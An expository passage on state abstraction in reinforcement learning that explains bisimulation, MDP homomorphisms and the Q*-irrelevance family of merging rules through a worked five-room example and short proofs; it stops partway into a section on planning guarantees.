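# Q*-irrelevance and bisimulation: which details of an environment reward-based state abstractions discard

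## Markov decision processes, action values and what it means to merge states

A state abstraction is a rule by which a learning agent treats different situations as the same. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies agents that learn how to act from experience and a numerical reward. Such agents usually face far more situations than they can learn about one by one. Lehnert, Littman and Frank (2020), in *Reward-predictive representations generalize across tasks in reinforcement learning*, give the example of an Atari video game, where an agent without abstraction would have to memorise a good action for every arrangement of pixels on the screen. If the agent can treat some of these arrangements as the same, what it learns about one also applies to the others.

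Merging states discards detail, and the difficulty is knowing which detail can be discarded. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, 2020) describes a wide hallway with an exit at the far end. A position in the hallway has two coordinates, but someone who only wants to get out needs to know how far along they are, not how close they are to the left-hand wall. A grid N squares wide and M squares long can therefore be reduced to M positions without losing anything they need.

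Abel traces research on state abstraction back to early work by Fox and Whitt on approximating dynamic programs, which are methods for solving a decision problem step by step. Many rules for merging states followed, and Li, Walsh and Littman (2006) brought them into a single scheme in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*. The scheme runs from bisimulation, a strict rule that preserves a great deal, through Q\*-irrelevance to the looser a\*-irrelevance and π\*-irrelevance. All of these rules assume the same model of the environment.

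### The decision problem

A Markov decision process, or MDP, has five parts: a set of states, a set of actions, the probability P(s′ | s, a) of arriving in state s′ after taking action a in state s, the expected reward R(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the probabilities of what comes next depend only on the current state and action, not on the earlier history. Abel notes that if an environment lacks this property, adding the last few steps to the description of the state typically restores it.

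The discount factor γ sets how much a delayed reward counts. A reward that arrives t steps from now is multiplied by γᵗ, so with γ = 0.9 a reward of 10 is worth 9 if it arrives one step from now. Discounting also keeps totals finite. If no reward exceeds some maximum, no discounted sum exceeds that maximum divided by 1 − γ, or ten times the maximum when γ = 0.9.

A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state, possibly at random with fixed probabilities. The value of a state under a policy is the discounted reward an agent can expect if it starts there and follows the policy. An action value is more specific: it is the expected discounted reward from taking a particular action first and following the policy afterwards. Of most interest are the values under the best possible behaviour. V\*(s) is the most that an agent can expect from state s, and Q\*(s, a) is what it can expect if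 it takes action a in s and acts optimally from then on. The two are linked by V\*(s) = max_a Q\*(s, a), and Q\* satisfies the Bellman optimality equation:

Q\*(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) max_a′ Q\*(s′, a′)

In words, the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state, averaged over the possible next states. Q\* appears on both sides of the equation, which has exactly one solution. Value iteration approaches that solution by starting with any guess at the values, putting it into the right-hand side, taking the result as the new guess, and repeating.

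An agent that knows Q\* can act optimally without further planning by choosing the action with the highest value in its current state. Watkins and Dayan (1992) note in *Q-Learning* that there may be several optimal policies but only one Q\*. A rule that merges states by comparing their Q\* values is therefore well defined in every MDP, while one that compares their optimal actions has to deal with ties.

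### Five rooms

A small MDP illustrates these definitions. An agent stands in one of five rooms, A to E, and has two actions, "open" and "leave". Leaving always ends the episode. Opening ends it in three rooms and leads to another room in the other two. The discount factor is 0.9. Each room also has a wall whose colour, red or blue, is decided by a fair coin flip at every step, whatever the agent does. A state consists of a room and a colour, so there are ten states besides the terminal state.

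| Room | Open | Leave | Q\*(open) | Q\*(leave) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | pays 0, leads to C | pays 1, ends | 9 | 1 |
| B | pays 9, ends | pays 1, ends | 9 | 1 |
| C | pays 10, ends | pays 1, ends | 10 | 1 |
| D | pays 9, ends | pays 5, ends | 9 | 5 |
| E | pays 0, leads to B | pays 1, ends | 8.1 | 1 |

We can compute the values with the Bellman equation by working backwards from the end of the episode. In B, C and D both actions end the episode, so each action's value equals its immediate reward. Opening in A gives no immediate reward and leads to C, where the best action has value 10, so its value is 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. Opening in E also gives no immediate reward and leads to B, where the best action has value 9, so its value is 0 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.1.

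The wall colour does not affect the action values. An agent that opens in A arrives in red C or blue C with probability one half each, but both are worth 10, so the average is 10. Each row of the table therefore applies to two states. Opening is the best action in all ten states, although the rooms differ in the value of opening, how soon the reward comes and what the agent gives up by not leaving.

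### Learning values with and without a model

So far the rewards and transition probabilities have been given, but a learning agent starts without them. A model-based agent estimates them from experience and uses the estimates to choose its actions. A model-free agent learns values or a policy directly, without learning to predict the next state. Lehnert and colleagues describe a model-free agent as storing the net reward it predicts for an action, without needing to represent the particular states the action leads to.

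The standard model-free method is Q-learning. The agent keeps a table with one estimate Q(s, a) for every pair of state and action. Each time it takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in s′, it changes a single entry:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max_a′ Q(s′, a′) ]

The learning rate α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how far the old estimate moves towards the new estimate in the square brackets. The new estimate is the right-hand side of the Bellman equation with one observed reward and one observed next state in place of the averages.

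Suppose an agent in the five rooms starts with every estimate at 0 and uses α = 0.5. It opens in red A, receives nothing and arrives in blue C. The estimate for opening in red A stays at 0 because both estimates for blue C are still 0. The agent then opens in blue C and receives 10, which ends the episode and raises the estimate for opening in blue C to 5. In a later episode, it opens in red A and again reaches blue C. The evidence is now 0 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, so the estimate for opening in red A moves halfway there, to 2.25. With enough repetitions, it will approach 9. The agent never records that A leads to C. It stores twenty estimates, two for each state, whereas a model-based agent would store a reward and the probability of every possible next state for each of the same twenty state-action pairs.

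The agent also wastes experience in this example, because the table has separate entries for red C and blue C and the agent must learn each one from scratch. If the coin had fallen the other way on the second visit, the agent would have arrived in red C, for which it had learned nothing, and its estimate for red A would have stayed at 0.

Watkins and Dayan proved that the estimates converge to Q\* with probability 1 if the rewards are bounded, the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, and the learning rates for each state-action pair shrink so that their sum is infinite but the sum of their squares is finite. The proof also assumes a table with a separate entry for each pair, and Watkins and Dayan caution that Q-learning may fail to converge correctly with other representations. Merging states replaces that table with a smaller one, so the guarantee does not automatically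 apply.

The distinction between model-free and model-based agents is not sharp. Watkins and Dayan observe that an agent which remembers its past episodes can feed them through the Q-learning update more than once. In the limit of endless replay, it learns the actions that would be optimal if its sample of experience were the true environment. A model-based agent computes the same actions from its estimates. An agent that keeps a raw record of its experience can therefore hold the same information as a model without learning to predict the next state.

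### Merging states

A state abstraction is a function φ that maps each state of the original MDP, called a ground state, to an abstract state. Ground states that map to the same abstract state form a class, and an agent that uses φ sees only which class the current state belongs to. The classes divide the state space without overlap, so choosing an abstraction means choosing a partition. An MDP with only ten states has 115,975 possible partitions.

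One abstraction is finer than a second, and the second is coarser, if the second merges every pair of states that the first merges. For example, grouping addresses by city is finer than grouping them by country. The finest abstraction merges nothing, and the coarsest puts every state into a single class. Many pairs of abstractions cannot be ordered this way. On a square grid, merging the squares of each column is neither finer nor coarser than merging the squares of each row.

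Once the states fall into classes, one can build a smaller MDP whose states are the classes themselves. The members of a class may differ in their rewards and transitions, so the construction has to average over them. It gives each ground state s a weight w(s), with the weights in each class adding up to 1, and defines the reward and transition probabilities of a class c as

R_φ(c, a) = Σ_{s in c} w(s) R(s, a)

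P_φ(c′ | c, a) = Σ_{s in c} w(s) Σ_{s′ in c′} P(s′ | s, a)

The result is the abstract MDP. Lehnert and colleagues illustrate it with a three-by-three grid in which an agent earns a reward of 1 for stepping from the middle column into the right-hand one. They merge all nine squares into one class and weight them equally. Moving right earns the reward from three of the nine squares, so its reward in the abstract MDP is 1/3, and the reward for every other action is 0. The best abstract policy is to move right, which Lehnert and colleagues take to be optimal in the full grid too. But the abstract MDP's reward of 1/3 is a wrong prediction for every square, since moving right from any of them earns either 1 or 0.

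Even this success depends on the weights. If all the weight lay on the three squares of the left-hand column, no action in the abstract MDP would give any reward, so moving right would have no higher value than any other action. Van Roy (2006), in *Performance Loss Bounds for Approximate Value Iteration with State Aggregation*, studied a method that gives all the states in a class the same estimated value. He found advantages in weighting states by the invariant distribution of a suitable policy, which is roughly the share of time that an agent following the policy spends in each state over the long run.

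A model-free agent can skip the construction and apply Q-learning to the classes directly. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, by Walsh, Li and Littman, writes the update in the same form as before, with φ(s) and φ(s′) in place of s and s′. The agent's behaviour while it learns then determines the weights, because they depend on how often it visits each member of a class. The classes may also lack the Markov property, because the agent's history can hold information that its current class does not. In the nine-square grid, an agent that has just moved left twice must be in the left-hand column, so its next move to the right cannot earn a reward.

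To judge an abstraction, one applies the abstract policy in the original MDP, where the agent takes in each ground state the action that the policy assigns to that state's class. The value loss is the amount by which this policy's value falls below V\*. Abel separates two requirements. First, some policy that treats all members of a class alike must achieve high value, because an agent cannot learn a policy that it cannot represent. Second, the agent must be able to find such a policy, which is not guaranteed even if one exists, because averaging may distort the rewards and transitions from which the agent learns.

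### Which differences an agent can ignore

The central question is which differences between states an agent can ignore without losing reward. *Homomorphic Mappings for Value-Preserving State Aggregation in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) aims to ensure that an optimal policy of the abstract MDP remains optimal in the original one, a property it calls optimal policy equivalence. A merging rule can secure this by preserving a great deal about the environment, which leaves many classes, or it can preserve only what the choice of action requires and compress much further.

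Which details are irrelevant may also depend on what is rewarded. In Abel's hallway, the sideways coordinate is irrelevant to someone who wants only to reach the exit, but with the same floor plan it would matter to someone who could also collect coins along the left-hand wall. Q\* combines an environment's layout and rewards in a single number, which is all that a Q-learning agent estimates. The agent's representation of its surroundings may therefore depend on its goal. How far this is true depends on which states the agent merges and what they have in common.

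## Bisimulation: merging states that predict the same rewards under every course of action

Bisimulation is the strictest rule in Li, Walsh and Littman's scheme, apart from the trivial one that merges nothing. It lets two states share a class only if, for every action, the reward and the next class can be predicted as accurately from the class alone as from the full state. *Learning Causal State Representations of Partially Observable Environments* (Zhang, Lipton and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a robot that washes dishes in a kitchen. New wallpaper does not affect the task, so a bisimulation can ignore it and distinguish situations only by where the dishes are and how dirty they are. Li and his co-authors call their rule "model-irrelevance", and Zhang and colleagues point out that it is the same as bisimulation.

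### The definition and its circularity

A partition is a bisimulation if any two states s and t in the same class satisfy, for every action a,

R(s, a) = R(t, a)

P(c | s, a) = P(c | t, a) for every class c

Here P(c | s, a) is the probability of arriving in class c, the sum of P(s′ | s, a) over all states s′ in c. Merged states may lead to different states, as long as they lead to the same classes with the same probabilities.

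Because R is an expected reward, a state in which an action always gives a reward of 5 can merge with one in which it gives 0 or 10 with equal probability. *Equivalence Relations in Fully and Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Castro, Panangaden and Precup, 2009) uses a stricter version of bisimulation that compares the whole distribution of rewards, since the variance may also matter. For an agent that maximises expected discounted reward, the average rewards are enough.

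The definition is circular, because to check whether two states belong in the same class, we must already know the classes to which their actions lead. If every episode ends after a fixed number of steps, we can start from the last step and work backwards, but many environments contain loops. Suppose that, whatever the agent does, state X gives a reward of 1 and leads to Y, and Y gives a reward of 1 and leads to X. The definition holds if X and Y share a class, because both then lead into that class with certainty. It also holds if each has its own class, because there is then no pair to compare.

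An MDP can therefore have many bisimulations. The partition that merges nothing is always one of them. In the five-room example, we can choose separately for each room whether to merge its red and blue versions. This gives 2⁵ = 32 bisimulations among the 115,975 possible partitions.

One bisimulation is coarser than all the others, which resolves the circle. Any two bisimulations can be joined by putting two states in the same new class if a chain of states connects them in which each neighbouring pair shares a class in at least one of the two partitions. Neighbours in the chain have equal rewards and equal probabilities of entering each old class of the partition that merges them. Each new class is a union of whole old classes, so neighbours also have equal probabilities of entering each new class. These equalities carry along the chain, so the joined partition is also a bisimulation. Joining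 all the bisimulations of an MDP in this way produces the coarsest one. Two states are bisimilar if this coarsest bisimulation merges them, as it does X and Y in the loop above.

Bisimulation comes from the theory of concurrent processes, or programs that run side by side, where it serves as a criterion for when two systems behave alike. Larsen and Skou (1989) developed a version for systems with random transitions in *Bisimulation Through Probabilistic Testing (Preliminary Report)*. Dean and Givan (1997) applied it to planning problems in *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes* and noted its close relation to lumpability, an older property of Markov chains that concerns when one can group the states and still have a Markov chain. Givan, Dean and Greig (2003) developed the theory further in *Equivalence Notions and Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes*, and later work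 usually uses their definition.

### Finding the coarsest bisimulation

Dean and Givan find the coarsest bisimulation by starting with classes that are too large and splitting them. They first group states that give the same reward for every action. They then look for a class whose states differ in their probability of entering some class under some action, and split it into groups of states with the same probability. They repeat this until no class needs splitting.

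In the five rooms, the initial grouping puts states together if they give the same rewards for opening and leaving. A and E both give 0 for opening and 1 for leaving, while B, C and D each have a different pair of rewards. The initial classes are therefore {A, E}, {B}, {C} and {D}, each containing both wall colours, plus a class for the terminal state, where no action earns a reward. The next pass separates A and E because opening leads from A to the class of C and from E to the class of B. A further pass splits nothing. Red A and blue A, for example, both lead to the class of C with probability 1 when the agent opens and to the terminal state when it leaves. The final grouping merges the ten non-terminal states into five, discarding only the wall colour.

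This procedure never separates bisimilar states. They have equal rewards, so they start in the same class. At every later stage, each class is a union of classes of the coarsest bisimulation. If two states differ in their probability of entering that union, they must also differ in their probability of entering at least one of the classes in it, so they are not bisimilar. When the splitting stops, the partition is a bisimulation, and it is the coarsest one because every split was necessary.

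The merged states may keep a variable in some situations and drop it in others. Dean and Givan describe an environment with three true-or-false variables, here called F, G and H. The reward is 1 when F is true and 0 otherwise. The chance that F is true at the next step depends on G, but only while F is false. H has no influence on F or G. The algorithm reduces the eight states to three classes: F true, F false with G true, and F and G both false. A method that had to keep or drop whole variables would need both F and G and end with four classes.

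If an algorithm makes every required split and some unnecessary ones, it produces extra classes, but Dean and Givan prove that the reduced MDP still yields an optimal policy. They also show that several earlier planning methods amount to minimisation with unnecessary splits, which often take less computation than the exact ones.

### Why merged states have the same values

Merged states share the optimal value of every action. Ravindran (2004), in *An Algebraic Approach to Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, proves a generalisation of this result along the lines of Givan, Dean and Greig, by following value iteration one step at a time. Let Q₀(s, a) = R(s, a), and for each n define

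Qₙ₊₁(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) Vₙ(s′), where Vₙ(s′) = max_a′ Qₙ(s′, a′)

Merged states agree on Q₀ because they have the same rewards. Now suppose that they agree on Qₙ. Then Vₙ is the same for every state in a class c, and we can write it as Vₙ(c) and collect the terms of the sum by class:

Qₙ₊₁(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ_c P(c | s, a) Vₙ(c)

Everything on the right-hand side is equal for merged states, so their Qₙ₊₁ values are equal too. By induction, their values are equal at every step, and because Qₙ converges to Q\*, they have the same Q\*.

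The same grouping of terms removes the difficulties we had when we merged all nine squares of a small grid. That abstract MDP averaged over squares with different rewards, so its predictions depended on the weights. Members of a bisimulation class have the same expected reward for each action and the same probability of moving to each class, so every choice of weights gives the same abstract MDP. An optimal policy of that MDP is optimal in the original one. The classes also have the Markov property, since knowing the agent's history cannot improve a prediction that is already the same for every member of the class. If rewards are deterministic, as in the five rooms, Q-learning on the classes is Q-learning in a smaller MDP, so Watkins and Dayan's convergence proof applies.

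Bisimulation preserves more than optimal values. Suppose that an agent starts in s and takes a fixed sequence of actions a₁, …, aₙ, and write ρ(s; a₁, …, aₙ) for the reward it can expect at the last step. For a single action this is R(s, a₁), which is equal for merged states. For a longer sequence, we can again group the next states by class:

ρ(s; a₁, …, aₙ) = Σ_c P(c | s, a₁) ρ(c; a₂, …, aₙ)

The same induction shows that merged states agree on the expected reward at every step of every action sequence. Rooms A and B do not, although their Q\* values are identical. Opening twice yields 0 and then 10 in A, but in B the first opening yields 9 and ends the episode.

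States can yield the same rewards under every fixed sequence of actions without being bisimilar, so this property can't be used to define bisimulation and avoid the circularity. The theory of finite-state machines has an equivalence of this type, but Givan, Dean and Greig report that its generalisation to MDPs is not useful. Consider two versions of a game in which a correct bet on a coin toss pays 1. In the first, the coin lands during an initial step, and the agent sees the result before it bets. In the second, nothing happens during the initial step, and the agent bets before the toss. An agent that fixes its bet in advance wins half the time in either version, so the two starting states yield the same rewards under every fixed sequence of actions. But an agent that reacts to what it sees always wins the first version, so the starting states have values γ and γ/2 and should not be merged.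 Bisimulation keeps them separate because they lead to different classes. After the coin has landed, a bet on heads is certain to win or certain to lose, whereas before the toss it has an even chance.

Castro and colleagues give a counterexample with only one action. Two states give every sequence of rewards the same probability, but from one of them chance determines the later rewards a step earlier. The states are not bisimilar, even though an agent with no choice of action could not profit from the difference. Castro and colleagues also show how to repair the simpler definition. They first group states with equal immediate reward and compare the probabilities of whole sequences of rewards and classes. They then split any class whose states differ in these probabilities, and repeat the comparison with the finer classes until the partition stops changing. The result is the coarsest bisimulation,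 but the repetition brings back the circularity that the simpler definition avoided.

### Unused actions, constant rewards and moving pictures

Bisimulation compares all actions, including those that an optimal agent never takes. In both B and D, opening gives a reward of 9 and ends the episode. The rooms differ only in the reward for leaving, which is 1 in B and 5 in D. An optimal agent opens in both rooms and never receives either reward for leaving, but bisimulation still does not merge the rooms.

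Such a difference also separates earlier states that lead to it. Suppose we add a sixth room, F, which is like E except that opening leads to D instead of B. E and F have the same immediate rewards and the same optimal action values, 8.1 for opening and 1 for leaving. Bisimulation still separates them because it has already separated B from D. In a large environment, one reward that the optimal policy never collects can split a long series of earlier states that can reach it.

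Bisimulation discards any detail of the environment's dynamics that doesn't affect reward. If every action gives the same reward in every state, the partition with a single class satisfies the definition, because the rewards match and every action leads into that class with probability 1. The coarsest bisimulation then has one class, and the abstract MDP has one state, whether the environment is an empty grid or a detailed simulation of a city.

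For all states to merge, the reward must be constant over all of them, including the terminal one. If every reward in the five rooms were 0, all ten states and the terminal state would merge. If every action taken in a room gave a reward of 1, the terminal state would still give 0, so it would matter how long the agent could stay in the game. Opening in A or E would lead to another room and another reward, while opening in B, C or D would end the episode. The coarsest bisimulation would then have two classes of rooms, {A, E} and {B, C, D}, which would differ only in how many more rewards the agent could collect.

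Whether bisimulation keeps a detail does not depend on how predictable the detail is. In the five rooms, the wall colour is random, so even a complete model could predict only the odds of each next colour. Suppose each wall instead showed a film in which every frame determined the next. A model of the observations would have to include the film, but the coarsest bisimulation would still drop it, because the frames affect neither the rewards nor the movement between rooms. The coarsest bisimulation therefore models only what matters for one particular reward, and a new reward could depend on what it leaves out.

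### Homomorphisms and mirror images

Bisimulation compares the same action in both states, so it misses similarities that appear only when the actions are swapped. In a square grid whose layout and goal are symmetric about a diagonal, moving east from a square on one side has the same effect, up to reflection, as moving north from its mirror image. The two squares are equally far from the goal and pose the same problem, but bisimulation generally cannot merge them because moving east from both does not lead to mirror-image squares.

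Ravindran and his adviser Andrew Barto addressed this with MDP homomorphisms. A homomorphism maps each state s to an abstract state φ(s), and it also translates each action a available in s into an abstract action g_s(a). The translation can vary from state to state. It must preserve rewards and the probabilities of reaching each abstract state c:

R_φ(φ(s), g_s(a)) = R(s, a)

P_φ(c | φ(s), g_s(a)) = P(c | s, a)

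If every g_s leaves the actions as they are, these conditions reduce to those of bisimulation.

Ravindran gives a four-state example that bisimulation cannot reduce. We can call the states "start", "left", "right" and "end", and the actions 1 and 2. From the start, action 1 leads to the left state with probability 0.8 and to the right state with probability 0.2, and action 2 reverses these probabilities. In the left state, action 1 gives a reward of 0.8 and leads to the end with probability 0.8, while action 2 gives a reward of 0.2 and leads to the end with probability 0.2. If the agent does not reach the end, it returns to the start. The right state is the same, but with the two actions swapped. Actions in the start and end states give no reward, and the agent cannot leave the end state.

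Partition refinement separates left from right immediately, because action 1 gives a reward of 0.8 in one and 0.2 in the other. It then separates the start from the end, which leaves no states merged. A homomorphism can merge left and right by mapping action 1 in the left state and action 2 in the right state to the same abstract action. Both actions at the start then lead to the merged state with certainty, so they can become a single action. The two actions in the end state can also become one. This reduces the MDP from eight state-action pairs to four.

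The earlier induction on the steps of value iteration also works here, with translated actions in place of identical ones. It shows that Q\*(s, a) equals the optimal value of g_s(a) in φ(s). Ravindran proves that an optimal policy of the abstract MDP gives an optimal policy of the original. To use the abstract policy in the original MDP, the agent translates the chosen abstract action back into an action for its actual state. If several actions translate to the same abstract action, Ravindran's construction divides that abstract action's probability equally among them.

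This last step means that the agent cannot completely forget what the homomorphism merges. On the symmetric grid, it can apply what it learned on one side of the diagonal to the other, but it still has to know which side it is on to choose between east and north. *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (Rosas, 2026) gives the example of walking. "Advance the free leg" means moving the right leg when the left is planted and the left leg when the right is planted. A walker can learn a single rule for both halves of the stride, but has to keep track of which leg is free.

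### Exact equality and the cost of finding it

Bisimulation requires exact equality, so even the smallest numerical difference prevents a merger. If opening in blue C gave a reward of 10.001 instead of 10, the two colours of C would no longer be bisimilar, and the five classes would become six. Red A and blue A would stay together only because the coin gives both the same chance of reaching blue C. If the wall kept its colour throughout an episode, red A would lead to red C and blue A to blue C, and the 0.001 difference would split A too. *Model Reduction Techniques for Computing Approximately Optimal Solutions for Markov Decision Processes* (Dean, Givan and Leach, 1997) therefore allowed the members of a class to differ by up to a chosen ε, and bisimulation metrics later replaced the yes-or-no test with a distance.

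Applying the exact rule does not take much computation if the complete table of rewards and transition probabilities is available. Every split adds at least one class, so there are fewer splits than final classes. Dean and Givan show that the number of checks between pairs of classes grows at most with the square of the final number of classes. For the version that partitions state-action pairs, Ravindran gives a running time that is quadratic in the number of classes and linear in the number of pairs. Even-Dar and Mansour (2003), in *Approximate Equivalence of Markov Decision Processes*, also give a polynomial-time algorithm that decides whether two MDPs are equivalent.

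However, a complete table is often too large to write down. An environment with 30 true-or-false variables has more than a billion states, although a one-page description of how each variable depends on a few others may be enough to specify it. Givan, Dean and Greig work directly with such descriptions, and the reduced MDP can have exponentially fewer states than the original. But Dean and Givan prove that finding the coarsest bisimulation from a compact description is NP-hard if logical formulas describe the classes, even when the answer has a short description. No known algorithm solves NP-hard problems quickly in every case. They attribute the difficulty to keeping the formulas in their simplest form. Without simplification, the algorithm can run in time polynomial in the size of its output, but that output may be much longer than necessary.

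Relaxing the rule makes the smallest model harder to find. Even-Dar and Mansour prove that finding the smallest MDP equivalent to a given one up to an error ε is NP-hard, even with the complete table. This result concerns approximate equivalence, and partition refinement solves the exact problem in polynomial time. Abel's summary, that finding the maximally compressing state abstraction is NP-hard, omits this distinction. One relevant difference is that approximate similarity is not transitive. Suppose three states give rewards of 1.00, 1.08 and 1.16, and we allow differences of up to 0.1. The middle state can merge with either neighbour, but all three cannot merge, so there is no single coarsest partition for an algorithm to find.

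All these results assume a known model, which a model-free agent does not have. Castro and colleagues describe the usual computation of bisimulation as global and model-based, and they suggest comparing sampled trajectories as a possible alternative. But suppose two states each lead to some class with probability one half. After 1,000 trials from each, the observed frequencies will match only about 2% of the time, so an agent that applied the exact rule to its estimates would nearly always separate the states. More trials could not confirm that the states are the same, because detecting a difference of δ between two probabilities near one half takes on the order of 1/δ² trials, and the exact rule separates states for any difference, however small.

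Guarantees for learning an abstraction from data therefore rely on further assumptions. Abel describes algorithms by Du and colleagues and by Misra and colleagues, with bounds on how much experience they need. Both assume that a small set of hidden states generates the agent's rich observations and that each observation can come from only one of them. Misra and colleagues merge states that have the same forward and backward transitions, a different criterion from bisimulation. Ortner and colleagues, also in Abel's survey, start from a given library of abstractions and assume that at least one of them produces an MDP. Their agent has to choose a suitable one, and the bound on its losses is relative to the best abstraction in the library.

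## Q*-irrelevance and coarser rules: merging states with the same optimal values or actions

Bisimulation separates rooms A and B of the five-room example, although their optimal action values are the same. An agent that only has to choose between opening and leaving does not need this distinction, since both rooms could share one row in a table of action values. The looser rules in Li, Walsh and Littman's scheme allow such mergers because they compare states by their action values or best actions, instead of by what the actions do.

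### Five rules from strict to loose

Li and colleagues distinguish five rules, all of which ignore the wall colour. The table gives the coarsest partition of the five rooms under each rule, and its counts leave out the terminal state.

| Rule | States may share a class only if | Partition of the rooms | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-irrelevance (bisimulation) | every action gives the same reward and the same probability of reaching each class | {A}, {B}, {C}, {D}, {E} | 5 |
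| Qπ-irrelevance | every action has the same value under every policy | {A}, {B}, {C}, {D}, {E} | 5 |
| Q\*-irrelevance | every action has the same optimal value | {A, B}, {C}, {D}, {E} | 4 |
| a\*-irrelevance | they share an optimal action and its value | {A, B, D}, {C}, {E} | 3 |
| π\*-irrelevance | they share an optimal action | {A, B, C, D, E} | 1 |

Q\*-irrelevance merges A and B, which differ only in the timing of the reward, so it discards that timing. Under a\*-irrelevance, D joins their class, although leaving yields 5 in D and only 1 in A and B. The class therefore no longer determines what the agent gives up by opening. π\*-irrelevance merges all the rooms and preserves only the fact that opening is best.

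Qπ(s, a) is the value of action a in state s under a policy π, which need not be optimal. Qπ-irrelevance separates A from B because a policy might open in A and then leave in C. Opening in A would be worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 under that policy, while opening in B would still be worth 9. If leaving C also gave a reward of 10, opening in A would be worth 9 under every policy, and Qπ-irrelevance would merge A with B. Bisimulation would still separate them because their immediate rewards differ.

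"Every policy" must mean every policy that acts the same way in all states of a class. Suppose the wall keeps its colour throughout an episode, so that red A leads to red C and blue A to blue C. The two colours of each room are still bisimilar. But a policy that opens in red C and leaves in blue C gives opening a value of 9 in red A and 0.9 in blue A. Without the restriction, then, bisimulation would not imply Qπ-irrelevance. An agent that sees only the classes could not follow such a policy.

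With the restriction, each rule implies the next. The earlier induction on value iteration shows that bisimulation implies Qπ-irrelevance once the best action is replaced with the action that π chooses.

In a finite MDP, policy iteration can be used to show that Qπ-irrelevance implies Q\*-irrelevance. The iteration starts with any policy that treats the members of a class alike, and switches in every state to an action with the highest value under that policy. By Qπ-irrelevance, the members of a class have the same action values, so they can all switch to the same action, and the new policy also treats them alike. Repeating this step leads to an optimal policy, whose action values are Q\*, so the members of a class agree on Q\*.

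Q\*-irrelevance implies a\*-irrelevance because states with the same Q\* values share an optimal action and its value. In turn, a\*-irrelevance implies π\*-irrelevance because it already requires states to share an optimal action. None of the reverse implications holds. Q\*-irrelevance merges A and B but Qπ-irrelevance does not, a\*-irrelevance merges B and D but Q\*-irrelevance does not, and π\*-irrelevance merges C and E but a\*-irrelevance does not.

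Q\*-irrelevance also avoids the circularity of bisimulation, because its coarsest partition follows directly from a table of Q\* values. Rules based on optimal actions may have no single coarsest partition when actions tie. Suppose "open" and "leave" are equally good in one state, only "open" is optimal in a second, and only "leave" is optimal in a third. Under π\*-irrelevance, the first state can merge with either of the others, but all three cannot share a class.

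Several methods used these rules before the scheme named them. Walsh and colleagues list Chapman and Kaelbling's G algorithm (1991), an early method for generalising over an agent's inputs, under Q\*-irrelevance, and McCallum's "utile distinctions" (1995) under a\*-irrelevance. Their example of π\*-irrelevance is "policy irrelevance", which Jong and Stone defined for variables in *State Abstraction Discovery from Irrelevant State Variables* (2005). Under this definition, an agent may ignore a variable if some optimal policy does not depend on it. Walsh and colleagues add that some of the listed methods do not find the coarsest partition that their rule permits.

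### A false model with the right values

The abstract MDP from merging A and B is wrong about both rooms. With equal weights, opening in the merged class gives a reward of (0 + 9)/2 = 4.5 and leads to C half of the time, but no room gives a reward of 4.5 for opening. The model is also wrong about longer sequences. It predicts that an agent that starts in E and opens twice has an even chance of reaching C, but the first opening always leads to B and the second ends the episode.

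Yet the model gives the correct value for opening in the merged class:

4.5 + 0.9 × ½ × 10 = 9

The weights make no difference. If A has weight w and B has weight 1 − w, the value is

9(1 − w) + 0.9 × w × 10 = 9

More weight on A lowers the predicted immediate reward and raises the predicted chance of reaching C, and the two effects cancel.

Hutter (2014), in *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs*, proves that this holds for every Q\*-irrelevant partition and all weights. For an MDP, the proof is short. Let q(c, a) be the optimal value of action a that all members of class c share, and put q into the right-hand side of the abstract MDP's Bellman equation:

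R_φ(c, a) + γ Σ_c′ P_φ(c′ | c, a) max_a′ q(c′, a′)

= Σ_{s in c} w(s) [ R(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) V\*(s′) ]

= Σ_{s in c} w(s) Q\*(s, a)

= q(c, a)

The first equality follows from writing the abstract rewards and transitions as weighted averages and from the fact that max_a′ q(c′, a′) equals V\*(s′) for every s′ in c′. The second is the Bellman equation of the original MDP. The third holds because all states in c have the same Q\* values and their weights add up to 1. So q is the only solution of the abstract Bellman equation, and an agent that plans with the false model finds the true Q\* values. Hutter's theorem also covers environments without the Markov property and weights that differ between actions.

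The classes need not have the Markov property either. An agent that has just come from E must be in B, so its history helps it predict what opening will do. Hutter gives an example with four states and no choice of action, where two states share a class and have the same value. The probability that the next state is also in that class is one half from one of them and zero from the other.

Majeed and Hutter (2018), in *Performance Guarantees for Homomorphisms Beyond Markov Decision Processes*, show that Q\*-irrelevance can hide changes to both transitions and rewards. They start with a grid that is nearly symmetric about a diagonal, so a homomorphism can roughly merge each cell with its mirror image. In one cell, moving up leads to a neighbour with a value of 3.74, and moving down leads to one with a value of 3.01. Majeed and Hutter then reverse the two controls in that cell, so that "up"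 moves the agent down and vice versa. To compensate, they raise the reward for "up" by 0.73γ and lower the reward for "down" by the same amount, which leaves the Q\* values unchanged. A rule that compares only Q\* values therefore treats the altered cell the same way as the original. Infinitely many other combinations of rewards and transitions would also give the same values.

The merged model is reliable only for optimal values. Under a policy that opens everywhere except in C, where it leaves, opening in the merged class of A and B has the value 4.5 + 0.9 × ½ × 1 = 4.95, but the true values are 0.9 in A and 9 in B. This error matters in off-policy evaluation, which estimates how well one policy would perform from data that another policy generated. *Forward and Backward State Abstractions for Off-policy Evaluation* (2024) introduces separate irrelevance conditions for that task and contrasts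 them with the five rules, which concern learning an optimal policy.

### What planning and Q-learning can guarantee

For planning, Walsh and colleagues report that an optimal policy of the abstract MDP is also optimal in the original MDP under the first four rules, up to and including a\*-irrelevance, but not always under π\*-irrelevance.

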